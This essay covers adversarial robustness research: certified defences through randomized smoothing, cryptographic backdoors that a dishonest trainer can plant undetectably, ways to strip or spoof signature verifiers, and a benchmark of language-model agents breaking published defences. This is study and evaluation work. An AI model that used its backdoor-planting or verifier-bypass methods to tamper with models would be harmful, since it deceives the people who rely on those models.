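Each pixel gets its own Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ gives a noisy copy the most common label, and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an $L_2$ length below $R$ alters the answer of $g$, where

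$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, a Gaussian variable has probability 0.788 of falling below the point 0.8 standard deviations above its mean, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.788)=0.8$.

Changing the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can't change much. The vote changes most when $f$ has a straight boundary at right angles to $\delta$. With two classes, the top label's share then falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, which stays above one half until $\delta$ reaches length $R$. The proof assumes nothing else about $f$, so it works for a network of any size or design.

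The two-pixel model from the account of the C&W attack gives a radius that is easy to check. The true class leads by 2, and the gradient of that lead has length 5. Noise with $\sigma=0.5$ gives the lead a standard deviation of 2.5, so the true class wins on a noisy copy with probability $\Phi(2/2.5)=0.788$. The other class wins with probability 0.212, and

$$R=\frac{0.5}{2}\big(0.8-(-0.8)\big)=0.4.$$

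The C&W attack found an adversarial example at a distance of 0.4, so the nearest one is at most that far away. The certificate gives a lower bound on the same distance. The two bounds are always equal for a linear model, but there is usually a gap between them for a real network.

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a real network, so the defender estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower bound. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1 percent chance of certifying too large a radius. In the two-pixel example, this would typically give a radius of about 0.39, while 1,000 copies would give about 0.33. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$.

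### What the certificate covers

If an image has a certified radius of 0.5, no $L_2$ change smaller than 0.5 can alter the smoothed label. This holds for C&W, PGD and any future attack, even if the attacker knows everything about the model. The certificate can be wrong only if the random sample used to compute it was unrepresentative, which has a 0.1 percent chance of happening.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet classifier with noise of $\sigma=0.25$. It labelled 49 percent of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 67 percent. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. With $\sigma=1$, they certified 12 percent of images at a radius of 3, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44 percent.

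These radii are small for images of this size. If an attacker spreads an $L_2$ change of 0.5 evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, each value moves by about a third of one brightness level. The $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet allows $L_2$ changes of up to about 6, so the certificate covers only a small part of that budget. Adversarial training gives higher measured accuracies under that budget, but no guarantee.

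The certificate also applies to an ideal vote over infinitely many copies. A deployed system samples fewer copies and returns no label if the vote is too close. An attacker can look for a change just inside the certified radius that leaves the vote nearly tied. The ideal vote would still give the correct label, but the deployed system would repeatedly return none. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a graphics card, while an ordinary prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

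### What "unforgeable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, use a standard definition of unforgeability, which takes the form of a game. The attacker gets the public key, which can check signatures but not make them, and may ask the signer to sign any messages he likes, choosing each message after seeing the earlier signatures. He wins if he produces a message $m^*$ and a signature $s^*$ that the verifier accepts, unless the signer gave him exactly that pair. Even a new signature on an old message counts as a win. The scheme is unforgeable if every attacker with a realistic running time satisfies

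$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Verify}(vk,m^*,s^*)=\text{accept}\big]\le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

Here $vk$ is the public key and $n$ measures the scheme's strength, roughly the length of its keys. A realistic running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The right-hand side is negligible, meaning it eventually falls below $1/n$, $1/n^2$ and every other inverse power of $n$.

The proof that unforgeable signatures exist assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which nobody has proved. Breaking a well-designed scheme would mean solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe to be hard.

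ActiveGuard's forgery rate of at most 0.10 percent is a much weaker claim because it covers only three ways of making images, and testing more images wouldn't change that. If 10,000 images from one method all failed, the tester could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 images from that method would pass. The test wouldn't show how often a forger using a different method would succeed.

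Goldwasser and colleagues use a simple warm-up backdoor to show that a tiny chance of passing at random isn't enough either. The trainer divides the input's values into 2,048 groups and picks a secret bit for each. The backdoor opens if every group's bit matches whether its number of non-negative values is odd or even. A random input passes with probability $2^{-2048}$. But anyone who knows the groups can recover all 2,048 bits from a single triggered input by counting the non-negative values in each group. They can then trigger the backdoor on any other input by changing the sign of at most one value per group.

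### A trigger that needs the secret key

Goldwasser and colleagues then replace that count with a digital signature. They imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train its loan classifier. The company returns an accurate model $\tilde h$ that also contains a signature verifier. In the simplest version, each input is a string of bits with three parts: the main content $w$, one bit $y$, and $n$ bits $s$ where a signature can go. If $h$ is the honest model, then

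$$\tilde h(w,y,s)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \mathrm{Verify}(vk,(w,y),s)=\text{accept}\\ h(w,y,s)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To get a loan approved, the company sets $y$ to the answer it wants, signs $(w,y)$ and writes the signature into the last $n$ bits, which could be unimportant digits of the customer's details. This changes at most $n+1$ bits of the input. Every input without a valid signature gets the honest model's answer.

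Nobody without the secret key can efficiently find an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ, because such an input would have to contain a forged signature. However often the bank tests the model, it will see only the honest model's behaviour. The C&W attack wouldn't find the trigger, because the verifier gives it no gradient to follow.

Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues call this non-replicability, and their proof considers an observer who can request triggered versions of any inputs he chooses. If he then produces a new input that changes the model's answer, it can't contain a valid signature, since that would be a forgery, so it must be an ordinary adversarial example. He could have found that example without help by putting his own verification key into a copy of the model and using the matching secret key to answer his own requests.

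The access keys described earlier offer no such guarantee. A few dozen intercepted images might be enough to unlock LymphNode for many others.

Anyone who reads the description of $\tilde h$ may notice the verifier. Under further assumptions about hard mathematical problems, Goldwasser and colleagues also build backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even from the full weights and training data. The dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. These backdoors work for simple networks whose first layer is random, but they are easy to replicate. In one of them, the same pattern is added to any input to trigger the backdoor, so a single before-and-after pair reveals it. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a natural training method can have a backdoor that is both undetectable from the weights and training data and hard to replicate.

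Undetectable backdoors limit what anyone can learn by inspecting a finished model. Suppose some training method always produced networks with no adversarial examples. If a trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor in such a network, the backdoored version would have an adversarial example close to every input, and no efficient test could distinguish it from the robust one.

Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it changes the classifier instead of inspecting it. The noise added to copies of the input spoils the signature on nearly all of them, so the trigger hardly affects the vote. However, a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can plant a larger trigger and use an error-correcting code so that the signature survives.

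### Signatures on the defender's side

Garg, Jha and colleagues used signatures to defend classifiers in 2020. In their scheme, as Goldwasser and colleagues describe it, each legitimate input carries a signature and the classifier contains a verifier. Adversarial examples may still exist, but no efficient attacker can find them, because altering the content would require a new signature.

Using digital signatures as a defence requires inputs that arrive already signed. A camera could sign its photographs, much as Sun and Yang's camera watermarks them, but compressing a photograph would invalidate an ordinary signature. Like the watermark, a signature wouldn't protect against changes to the scene itself.

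In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) connected a signature verifier to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They first tested it as an attack, hiding a message and its signature in the last binary digits of an image's colour values. A valid signature reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92.29 to 0.80 percent. If the signature was even one pixel out of place, accuracy didn't change. The signature has 512 bits, so hiding it changes the image by at most 0.09 in $L_2$, about half the average change that Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack needed on their own CIFAR-10 network. A newer type of signature, designed to resist quantum computers, has about 19,000 bits, too many to fit into a CIFAR-10 image.

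Ngo and colleagues also tried three defensive uses. To authenticate users, the model gives correct answers only to those with a valid key. To prove ownership, the owner supplies signatures for 100 trigger images, and the verifier gives the images preset labels only if it receives those signatures. To trace leaks, the owner gives each of 100 users a copy with its own set of trigger labels.

| Use | What the accuracy measures | Dataset | With the right key or labels (%) | With the wrong ones (%) |
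|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Ordinary test images | CIFAR-10 | 92.26 | 9.91 |
| Authentication | Ordinary test images | ImageNet | 80.11 | 0.09 |
| Ownership | 100 trigger images | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 14 |
| Ownership | 100 trigger images | ImageNet | 100 | 0 |
| Tracing leaks | 100 trigger images | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10.04 |
| Tracing leaks | 100 trigger images | ImageNet | 100 | 0.10 |

These figures show that the program works as its designers intended. They provide little evidence about security, because none of the tests includes an attempt to bypass the verifier.

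### Getting round the verifier

A thief who has the model file can delete the verifier and keep the classifier without forging anything, as with ActiveGuard's control layer. Ngo and colleagues prove that their ownership mark survives any change to the classifier, but the proof assumes that the verifier stays in place. They also limit the attacker to sending queries, although they describe a threat in which he steals the model through malware or an insider, which would give him far more than query access.

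Fine-tuning would be a poor way to remove the verifier. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes its weights. However, a thief can cut the connection between the verifier and the output. This might be harder if the verifier and the rest of the network were merged using cryptographic obfuscation, which hides how a program works. Goldwasser and colleagues mention this idea but don't prove that it would work.

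A thief with only query access can train a new network on the model's outputs, and the copy won't contain the verifier. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest limiting queries or requiring authentication. The ownership mark also shows only that somebody attached a verifier. A thief could attach his own to the stolen classifier and score 100 percent on his own trigger images, so a judge would still need timestamps to determine whose verifier came first.

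The authentication scheme requires users to send their secret signing key with their images, so anyone who intercepts the key can replay it, as with an ActiveGuard key.

The wrong answers may also leak the right ones. When the key is invalid, the published algorithm swaps the top class's score with that of another class, chosen by hashing a small corner of the image. Suppose the true scores are 8 for cat, 3 for dog, 1 for fox and 0 for owl. An intruder sends the image twice, changing one corner pixel slightly the second time:

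| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Owl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer (cat and dog swapped) | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Second answer (cat and fox swapped) | 1 | 3 | 8 | 0 |

Dog and fox each came top in one of the two answers, and owl's score stayed the same. Cat's score changed but cat never came top, so the true label must be cat. If the hash picks the same class twice or picks the true class, the intruder can change the corner again. This attack is an inference from the algorithm, and it needs a service that returns scores as well as labels. If it works, an intruder can use the model without forging a signature or learning the key.

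Signatures also don't protect against the classifier's ordinary adversarial examples. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore define non-replicability by comparison. They show that triggered inputs don't help an attacker find adversarial examples, though he may find plenty without them. If C&W finds a small change that fools $h$, the same change almost certainly fools $\tilde h$, because the altered image won't contain a valid signature by accident.

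### A watermark, a defence or a transferable attack

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, prove a more general result about what is possible. They show that every learning task they consider has at least one of three things: a watermark, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack. A learning task here consists of inputs drawn from some distribution and a correct yes-or-no label for each, which some algorithm can learn with error at most $\varepsilon$. (In this theorem, $\varepsilon$ is an error rate and not a perturbation budget.)

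There are two players, Alice and Bob, and each has a limit on computing power, measured by the number of logic gates in a circuit. With $S$ as the larger limit, the definitions are roughly these:

| Scheme | What it achieves | Limit for its user | Limit for the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Alice makes an accurate model and a set of queries. A thief who has the model answers too many of them wrongly and can't tell them from ordinary inputs, but someone can answer them by training from scratch. | $S$ | Below $\sqrt S/\log S$ |
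| Defence | Bob makes an accurate model. He raises an alarm if Alice's queries would cause many errors, but not for ordinary inputs. | About $S$ | Below $\sqrt S/\log S$ |
| Transferable attack | Alice makes queries that Bob answers wrongly whatever model he trains, and that he can't tell from ordinary inputs. | $S$ | $S$ |

"Too many" wrong answers means an error rate above $2\varepsilon$. The defence tolerates up to $7\varepsilon$ before Bob has to raise the alarm.

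The proof turns watermarking into a game. Alice produces a model and some queries. Bob receives the model and, with equal probability, either her queries or ordinary inputs. He must answer them and say whether he thinks he is being tested. He wins on Alice's queries if he answers accurately or says he is being tested, but on ordinary inputs he must answer accurately and say he is not. He also wins if Alice's model is inaccurate. Each player has a finite number of possible circuits, so both have an optimal random mix of strategies, and these mixes determine how often Bob wins.

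If Bob wins at least 19 times in 24, he can build a defence. He trains his own model and runs his best strategy from the game on the incoming queries. He raises the alarm if the strategy raises it, or if the strategy's answers differ from his model's on more than $3\varepsilon$ of the queries. If the model gets more than $7\varepsilon$ of the queries wrong and the strategy gets at most $2\varepsilon$ wrong, their answers must differ on more than $5\varepsilon$, so he raises the alarm.

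If Bob wins less often, Alice has queries that small opponents can't reliably answer or detect. These queries serve as a watermark if somebody with a limit of $S$ can answer them by training from scratch, and are a transferable attack otherwise.

The square root arises because mixing strategies requires a larger circuit. A nearly optimal mix of circuits of size $s$ may need around $s\log s$ circuits, so a circuit that can run the whole mix has size about $s^2$. Głuch and colleagues derive from this the rule of thumb that a defender facing an attacker with computing budget $T$ should allow about $T^2$ for its own computation.

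### A transferable attack that works

Głuch and colleagues construct a task to show that the third possibility is real. The inputs are points on a circle, and a hidden line through the centre separates the two labels. Half of the points are encrypted in a way that lets anyone compute with the data without reading it. The answer for an encrypted point is an encrypted label.

Alice uses about $1/\varepsilon$ examples to estimate the line, then picks a point within about $\varepsilon$ of it and encrypts it. Bob has a larger budget, of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, but his estimate of the line still has an error of about $10\varepsilon^2$. Since all of Alice's encrypted points lie in the narrow region where his mistakes fall, he gets a fraction of about $10\varepsilon$ of them wrong. She encrypts half of her queries, to match the ordinary inputs, so his overall error is about $5\varepsilon$, well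 above $2\varepsilon$. The encryption hides from him that her points are unusually close to the line.

The example falls slightly outside the main theorem because one label has many valid encryptions. But Głuch and colleagues also prove that any transferable attack requires some cryptographic hardness. Such an attack yields two data sources that differ greatly but that no opponent within the computing limit can tell apart.

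This notion is stricter than the transferability measured in experiments, because the queries must fool every model the opponent could train and also look like ordinary inputs. A false accuser in an ownership dispute only needs queries that fool the suspect's model and get past the judge.

### How much the theorem promises

The probabilities in the formal version are weak. Its defence lets ordinary inputs through with probability at least 13/24, and an attack succeeds with probability at most 11/24. A defender who decided whether to raise each alarm by coin toss would let ordinary inputs through with probability 12/24, and an attack would succeed with probability at most 12/24. The transferable attack only has to cause too many errors one time in eight. The formal theorem also guarantees its scheme for only a third of input sizes, which the informal version mentions only in a footnote.

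The watermark works only against thieves with much less computing power than the owner. This follows from its definition, because anyone with the owner's resources, including a thief, can answer the queries by training a model from scratch.

The three possibilities can overlap. When the correct labelling rule comes from a family of rules with a low VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the family can produce, a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power. Some of these tasks also have a watermark. The defence needs more resources as the VC dimension grows, and Głuch and colleagues note that standard guarantees of this kind are not very informative about deep networks because the networks' families of rules are so rich.

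The theorem sets no perturbation budget. An attack may use any inputs that the defender can't distinguish from ordinary ones, so the theorem doesn't predict how a model will do against C&W or PGD within a fixed distance. It also gives no practical way to find the scheme it shows must exist, because the number of possible strategies grows exponentially with circuit size. For a task such as recognising photographs, researchers still can't tell from the theorem which of the three schemes they have.

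## What a successful or failed attack shows

Few of the defences described so far come with a proof. The evidence for the others is mainly that attacks on them failed, and a failed attack is much weaker evidence that a defence works than a successful attack is that it doesn't.

The difference comes from what a defender claims. Robust accuracy at a budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change:

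$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(x')=y\ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\big].$$

An attack $A$ tries some of these changes and returns one altered image, $A(x)$. If the model still gets that image right, a different change might have fooled it, so

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)\le\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(A(x))=y\big].$$

A measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the defence's true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower it. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", because the defender has to show that no attack works. An attacker needs to find only one that works, and anyone can check the result by measuring how much the image was changed and running the altered image through the defence.

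Two respected attacks can give noticeably different bounds. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tests ImageNet models from RobustBench on the same 1,000 images, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255. One model scores 48.4 percent under 100 steps of PGD and 42.4 percent under AutoAttack. Another scores 46.0 and 43.1 percent respectively. The stronger attack reverses their order, though the two models then differ by only seven images.

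An attack can refute a defender's claim only if the claim includes a threat model, which states what the attacker may do. If the attacker may do anything, he can replace the image with a genuine picture of something else, and if the limits are unstated, the defender can dismiss any successful attack as out of bounds. Once the defender states the limits, an attack must stay within them to refute the claim. For example, if a defender claims that an MNIST classifier resists $L_2$ changes up to 1.5, altering every pixel by 0.1 exceeds the limit, because it makes an $L_2$ change of 2.8. Users learn something important if this fools the classifier, but it does not refute the claim.

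Researchers sometimes say an attack breaks a defence when it hasn't disproved the defence's guarantee. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, by Ghiasi and colleagues, as a way to break certified defences. The attack makes changes that people can't see but that are larger than the certified radius, and the altered image then gets its own certificate for the wrong label. This is a good reason not to treat a certificate as a sign that an image is genuine, but it doesn't contradict the original image's certificate, which never covered changes that large.

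Carlini and colleagues accept that a model robust to small changes under one norm may not be robust to what an attacker might do in practice. But they consider it almost certain that a model that fails against small changes will also fail under a more realistic threat model.

### Ten thousand failures

Defenders often report large tests, and a large test does measure something precisely. If an attack succeeds on each image with probability $p$, the chance that it fails on $n$ independent images in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce such a run 5 percent of the time is

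$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 failures, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the attack's success rate is below about 0.03 percent. After a million failures, the limit is 0.0003 percent.

But $p$ applies only to one attack, with one loss and one set of settings. Papernot and colleagues reported that an attack on their distilled MNIST network succeeded 0.5 percent of the time. Measured on 10,000 images, that result would put the attack's true rate between about 0.36 and 0.64 percent. The C&W attack then succeeded on every image. The first estimate could have been accurate without giving a defender any information about the second attack, and testing more images would only have made it more precise.

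Random trials have the same problem in a more extreme form. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion, where a million random tests have just under a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the fault. The odds can be far worse for adversarial examples. For instance, a 784-pixel image might lie 0.4 from a linear classifier's boundary in $L_2$ distance. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, a change of length 0.8 in a random direction crosses the boundary with a probability below $10^{-48}$, while a change of just over 0.4 along the gradient always crosses it.

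A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness if it had a good chance of succeeding. Trying different kinds of attack therefore gives better evidence than testing more images, and so do attempts by people who want the defence to fail. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has undergone both kinds of test since 2017, and its measured robust accuracy has fallen by less than two percentage points. This is much better evidence than the designers' own tests could have provided at publication, though it is not proof.

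### Broken code, a broken scheme or a broken idea

A successful attack may reveal a fault in the program, the design or the principle behind the design, and each kind of fault calls for a different response.

A bug in a defence's code can make the design look weaker than it is, but it can also hide a weakness. The writer Gwern Branwen's *'adversarial examples' directory* lists a 2024 paper in which Carlini broke a defence called Sabre by correcting one line of code, so the published robustness came from the bug. For the same reason, breaking a rough copy of a defence is weak evidence about the original. *AutoAdvExBench*, which tests whether AI agents can break published defences, warns that a successful attack in its tests is not a definitive break, because its versions of some defences may be simplified or poorly tuned.

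The attack on AI-Guardian, the backdoor defence with a secret on the server, showed a flaw in the defence's design rather than in its code. Before he had the designers' code, Carlini attacked a new implementation based on the paper's description. He trained 100 models with it, each with its own secret, and got the wrong label he wanted more than 90 percent of the time on every one. He then got nearly the same result on the designers' own models. A programming error in the original code could not explain both results, so the designers would have to change the design to fix the defence.

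Refuting the idea behind a defence takes more than breaking one version of it. Carlini's attack on the trapdoor defence defeated one way of using bait, and a detector that stores different signatures might do better. Ruling out a whole family of defences requires an argument that covers every member. For example, secretly shuffling an image's pixels cannot remove adversarial examples, whatever the key, because no shuffle changes the distance between two images. Repeated failures can also discredit an idea without ruling it out. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* defeated ten detectors and concluded that the properties researchers had believed intrinsic to adversarial examples were not.

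### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2021) gave an argument that covers nearly all detectors. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* proves that anyone with a robust detector can turn it into a robust classifier, though a very slow one.

A detector in his sense either labels or rejects each image. It is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The first condition excludes a detector that is safe only because it rejects everything.

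The new classifier may not reject anything. Given an image $\hat x$ that someone may have altered, it works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If the detector gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$, and an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to get $\hat x$. The search always finds something, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. Any image $x'$ that it finds satisfies

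$$\|x'-x\|\le\|x'-\hat x\|+\|\hat x-x\|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon,$$

and the detector never gives a wrong label that close to $x$. The classifier therefore gives the right answer for every change up to $\varepsilon/2$.

The two-pixel model from the account of the C&W attack shows the halving. The true class leads by 2, and the lead falls by at most 5 per unit of distance. Suppose a detector rejects any image where neither class leads by at least 1. To get a wrong label past it, an attacker has to turn a lead of 2 into a deficit of 1, which takes a distance of 0.6. The theorem then promises a classifier that resists any change smaller than 0.3. If the attacker moves the image by 0.28, the lead falls to 0.6 and the detector rejects it. An acceptable image of the true class is only 0.08 away, while the nearest acceptable image of the other class is 0.32 away,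 beyond the search radius of 0.3. (The model without the detector already resists changes up to 0.4, so the theorem gives a guarantee and not the best possible result.)

Engineers use the same reasoning to correct errors in messages. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the only valid blocks are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three to turn one valid block into the other. But it can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid block.

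Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects an image whenever another image within $\varepsilon/2$ gets a different label. Therefore, if we ignore computation, robust detection at $\varepsilon$ is as hard as robust classification at $\varepsilon/2$.

Tramèr's classifier is unusable in practice, because it would have to search every image within a given distance, which is impossible for a realistic network. But it needs no training data beyond the detector's, and Tramèr argues that data limited robust classifiers more than computation did. Adversarial training could already reach 100 percent robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but not on new ones. Bartoldson and colleagues have since raised robust accuracy by using more data and more computation. However, they used the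 extra computation in training, while Tramèr's classifier uses it only when labelling an image. If a detector implies a slow classifier far better than any researchers have built, a claim for the detector deserves as much suspicion as a claim for the classifier would.

### Testing the claims for detectors

To apply the theorem, Tramèr converted published detection rates into robust accuracy. An image counts as a failure if the model misclassifies the clean version, the detector wrongly rejects the clean version, or an attack on the image gets through. Adding the three rates gives a cautious estimate:

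$$\text{robust accuracy with detection}\ \ge\ 1-(\text{clean error}+\text{false positives}+\text{missed attacks}).$$

Raghuram and colleagues published a CIFAR-10 detector in 2021 with 5 percent clean error, 20 percent false positives and at most 19 percent missed attacks, for $L_2$ changes up to 4. Subtracting these rates from 100 percent leaves a robust accuracy of at least 56 percent. By the theorem, a slow classifier could then reach the same accuracy against changes up to 2. The best known classifier reached 10 percent at that size.

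Similarly, Miller and colleagues claimed in 2019 that their detector achieved the equivalent of 75 percent robust accuracy at an $L_2$ distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with the same robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best result was 30 percent. Either they had made a huge, unreported advance in robust classification, or their attacks were too weak.

Tramèr checked 14 detectors, some of them on several datasets, and found that 12 implied a classifier better than the best one known at the time. These are five of the claims:

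| Detector | Dataset and norm | Budget | Claimed robust accuracy with detection (%) | Best classifier at half the budget (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ | 2.9 | At least 75 | 30 |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ | 4.0 | At least 56 | 10 |
| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST, $L_2$ | 8.9 | At least 74 | 0 |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, $L_\infty$ | 26/255 | At least 7 | 5 |
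| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ | 8/255 | At least 66 | 79 |

The MNIST claim can be refuted without a theorem, because a distance of 8.9 is greater than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could usually just replace the image with that nearest digit.

The theorem can expose an implausibly strong claim, but a defence that passes this comparison can be just as weak as one that fails it. Roth and colleagues' claim passes because it was well below the best classifier, and Yu and colleagues' claim fails by only two points, but adaptive attacks got past both detectors almost every time.

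The comparison has to change as classifiers improve. The best CIFAR-10 classifier now has 73.71 percent robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, so a detector that claimed more than that at 16/255 would imply a new classifier record. A detector trained only on CIFAR-10's own images should be compared with a lower figure, because the record classifier was also trained on synthetic images.

Certified defences give some independent support for the factor of two, because their figures don't depend on the choice of attack. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had a certified accuracy of 39 percent at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37 percent at 8/255. At twice those perturbation sizes, they had 33 and 32 percent. He treats this as only suggestive, because a slow program could certify more images than a fast one by checking every possible change.

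The theorem applies only to measures of distance that obey the triangle inequality, which excludes the usual measure for stickers and other patches, the size of the altered area. It also can't convert a single AUC figure into robust accuracy, so the comparison isn't possible when a designer reports only that figure.

### What a break is worth

Researchers disagree about how much they learn when a defence fails. Carlini broke the trapdoor defence using only ordinary gradient descent, and he sees "few generalizable lessons" in such a break beyond the failure of that one defence. He says the few hours it took him were typical. The research community seems to agree with him. According to *AutoAdvExBench*, the community usually doesn't count breaking a single defence as a research contribution, which is why the well-known attack papers each break eight, nine, ten or thirteen.

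Those papers also suggest that he undervalues ordinary attacks. The tests of ten detectors used variants of the C&W attack throughout, and they changed what researchers believed about adversarial examples in general. Because the detectors rely on different traces, breaking all ten is stronger evidence against the assumption they share than breaking one would be.

Other benefits are harder to measure. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) says that the guidelines Tramèr and colleagues drew from their attacks have greatly reduced the number of weak defences that gain attention. But a leading security conference had accepted AI-Guardian despite obvious warning signs, and in 2023 Carlini asked conferences to find better ways of catching such papers.

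Defenders can reply that an imperfect defence still makes attacks harder. This kind of argument is reasonable, although Zhu and colleagues overestimated the difficulty of attacking AI-Guardian. On CIFAR-10, the dropout detector multiplied the distance to an adversarial example by about five, even against an attack designed for it. Defenders who claim added difficulty should measure it in the same way, against the easiest adaptive attack anyone can find. The difficulty may also fall quickly, because the first attacker has to work out the method and later ones can copy the code.

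Defenders can also point out that many attackers won't adapt. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of standard attacks and no adaptive ones. If one attacker in ten adapts, the detector still catches 85.5 percent of attacks. Whether that is useful depends on how much damage the remaining attacks do and on who the attackers are, which no benchmark can measure. A spam filter that misses about 15 percent of attacks may still be worth running, but a bank vault camera with the same miss rate probably isn't.

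Carlini and colleagues argue that this doesn't justify a claim of robustness. They give three reasons for studying defences: to stop real attackers, to learn how badly a system could fail in the worst case, and to compare machines with people. They say all three require an estimate of the system's greatest vulnerability, which a test against attackers who don't know about the defence doesn't provide. This argument is convincing for the second and third reasons. For the first, an operator might reasonably install a detector that stops only careless attackers, as long as nobody describes it as robust.

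A third reply is that defences improve when people attack them. Shan and colleagues' amended trapdoors stopped more attacks in their own tests than the version that Carlini broke. Attacks have improved other designs too, and adversarial training became much stronger once Mądry and colleagues replaced FGSM with PGD. But a designer who repairs a defence knows which attack it has to stop, and the next attacker will know about the repair. Until someone outside the team has tried a new adaptive attack on the amended version, there is about as much evidence for it as there was for the original before it failed.

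### Can an AI agent break a defence?

If breaking a defence is mostly routine work, a machine might be able to do it. Attacks on computer systems outside machine learning rely mainly on human ingenuity, but *The Attacker Moves Second* notes that simple algorithms such as PGD attack image classifiers far better than any person could. People have still had to adapt the algorithm to the defence. Carlini did this himself when GPT-4 wrote the code for his attack on AI-Guardian, and he was sure that writing the code by hand would have been faster.

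*AutoAdvExBench*, first released in March 2025, tests whether agents built on language models can attack a defence from start to finish. It contains 51 implementations of published defences, mostly in their designers' own code, and 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, which present defences from the literature in clean, simple code. The agent gets the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must produce altered versions of the images. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the clean ones.

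An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75 percent of the exercises but only 13 percent of the real defences. The paper's figures vary a little, with six of 51 (12 percent) in one place and nine in another. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent broke 21 percent of the real defences but only 54 percent of the exercises.

The failures show very little about the defences. The agent had to work in four stages: run the defence, get a gradient through it, use the gradient for FGSM, and extend that to PGD. These are the numbers for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 51 real defences:

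| Stage | Defences that reached it | Defences lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly | 31 | 20 |
| Get a gradient | 22 | 9 |
| Make FGSM work | 13 | 9 |
| Make PGD work | 11 | 2 |

In 29 of the 40 failures, the agent failed before it had attacked anything. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. These failures are therefore not evidence that the defences are secure.

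The published version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from July 2025, includes stronger results. An agent using Claude Opus 4 broke 79 percent of the exercises and 30 percent of the real defences, and the best combination of agents broke 87 percent of the exercises and 37 percent of the real defences. Opus 4 was barely ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the exercises but broke more than twice as many real defences, so success on exercises is a poor guide to success on real code. More capable models have appeared since, so the best agents can probably now break more than 37 percent of the real defences.

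### Automated attacks as a minimum test

The main argument for requiring an automated attack before publication is that it can reveal a fatal weakness for a few dollars, so designers have no good reason to skip it. Running the March 2025 agent cost between \$0.51 and \$3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Its successes are easy to verify, because anyone can measure the defence's accuracy on the altered images.

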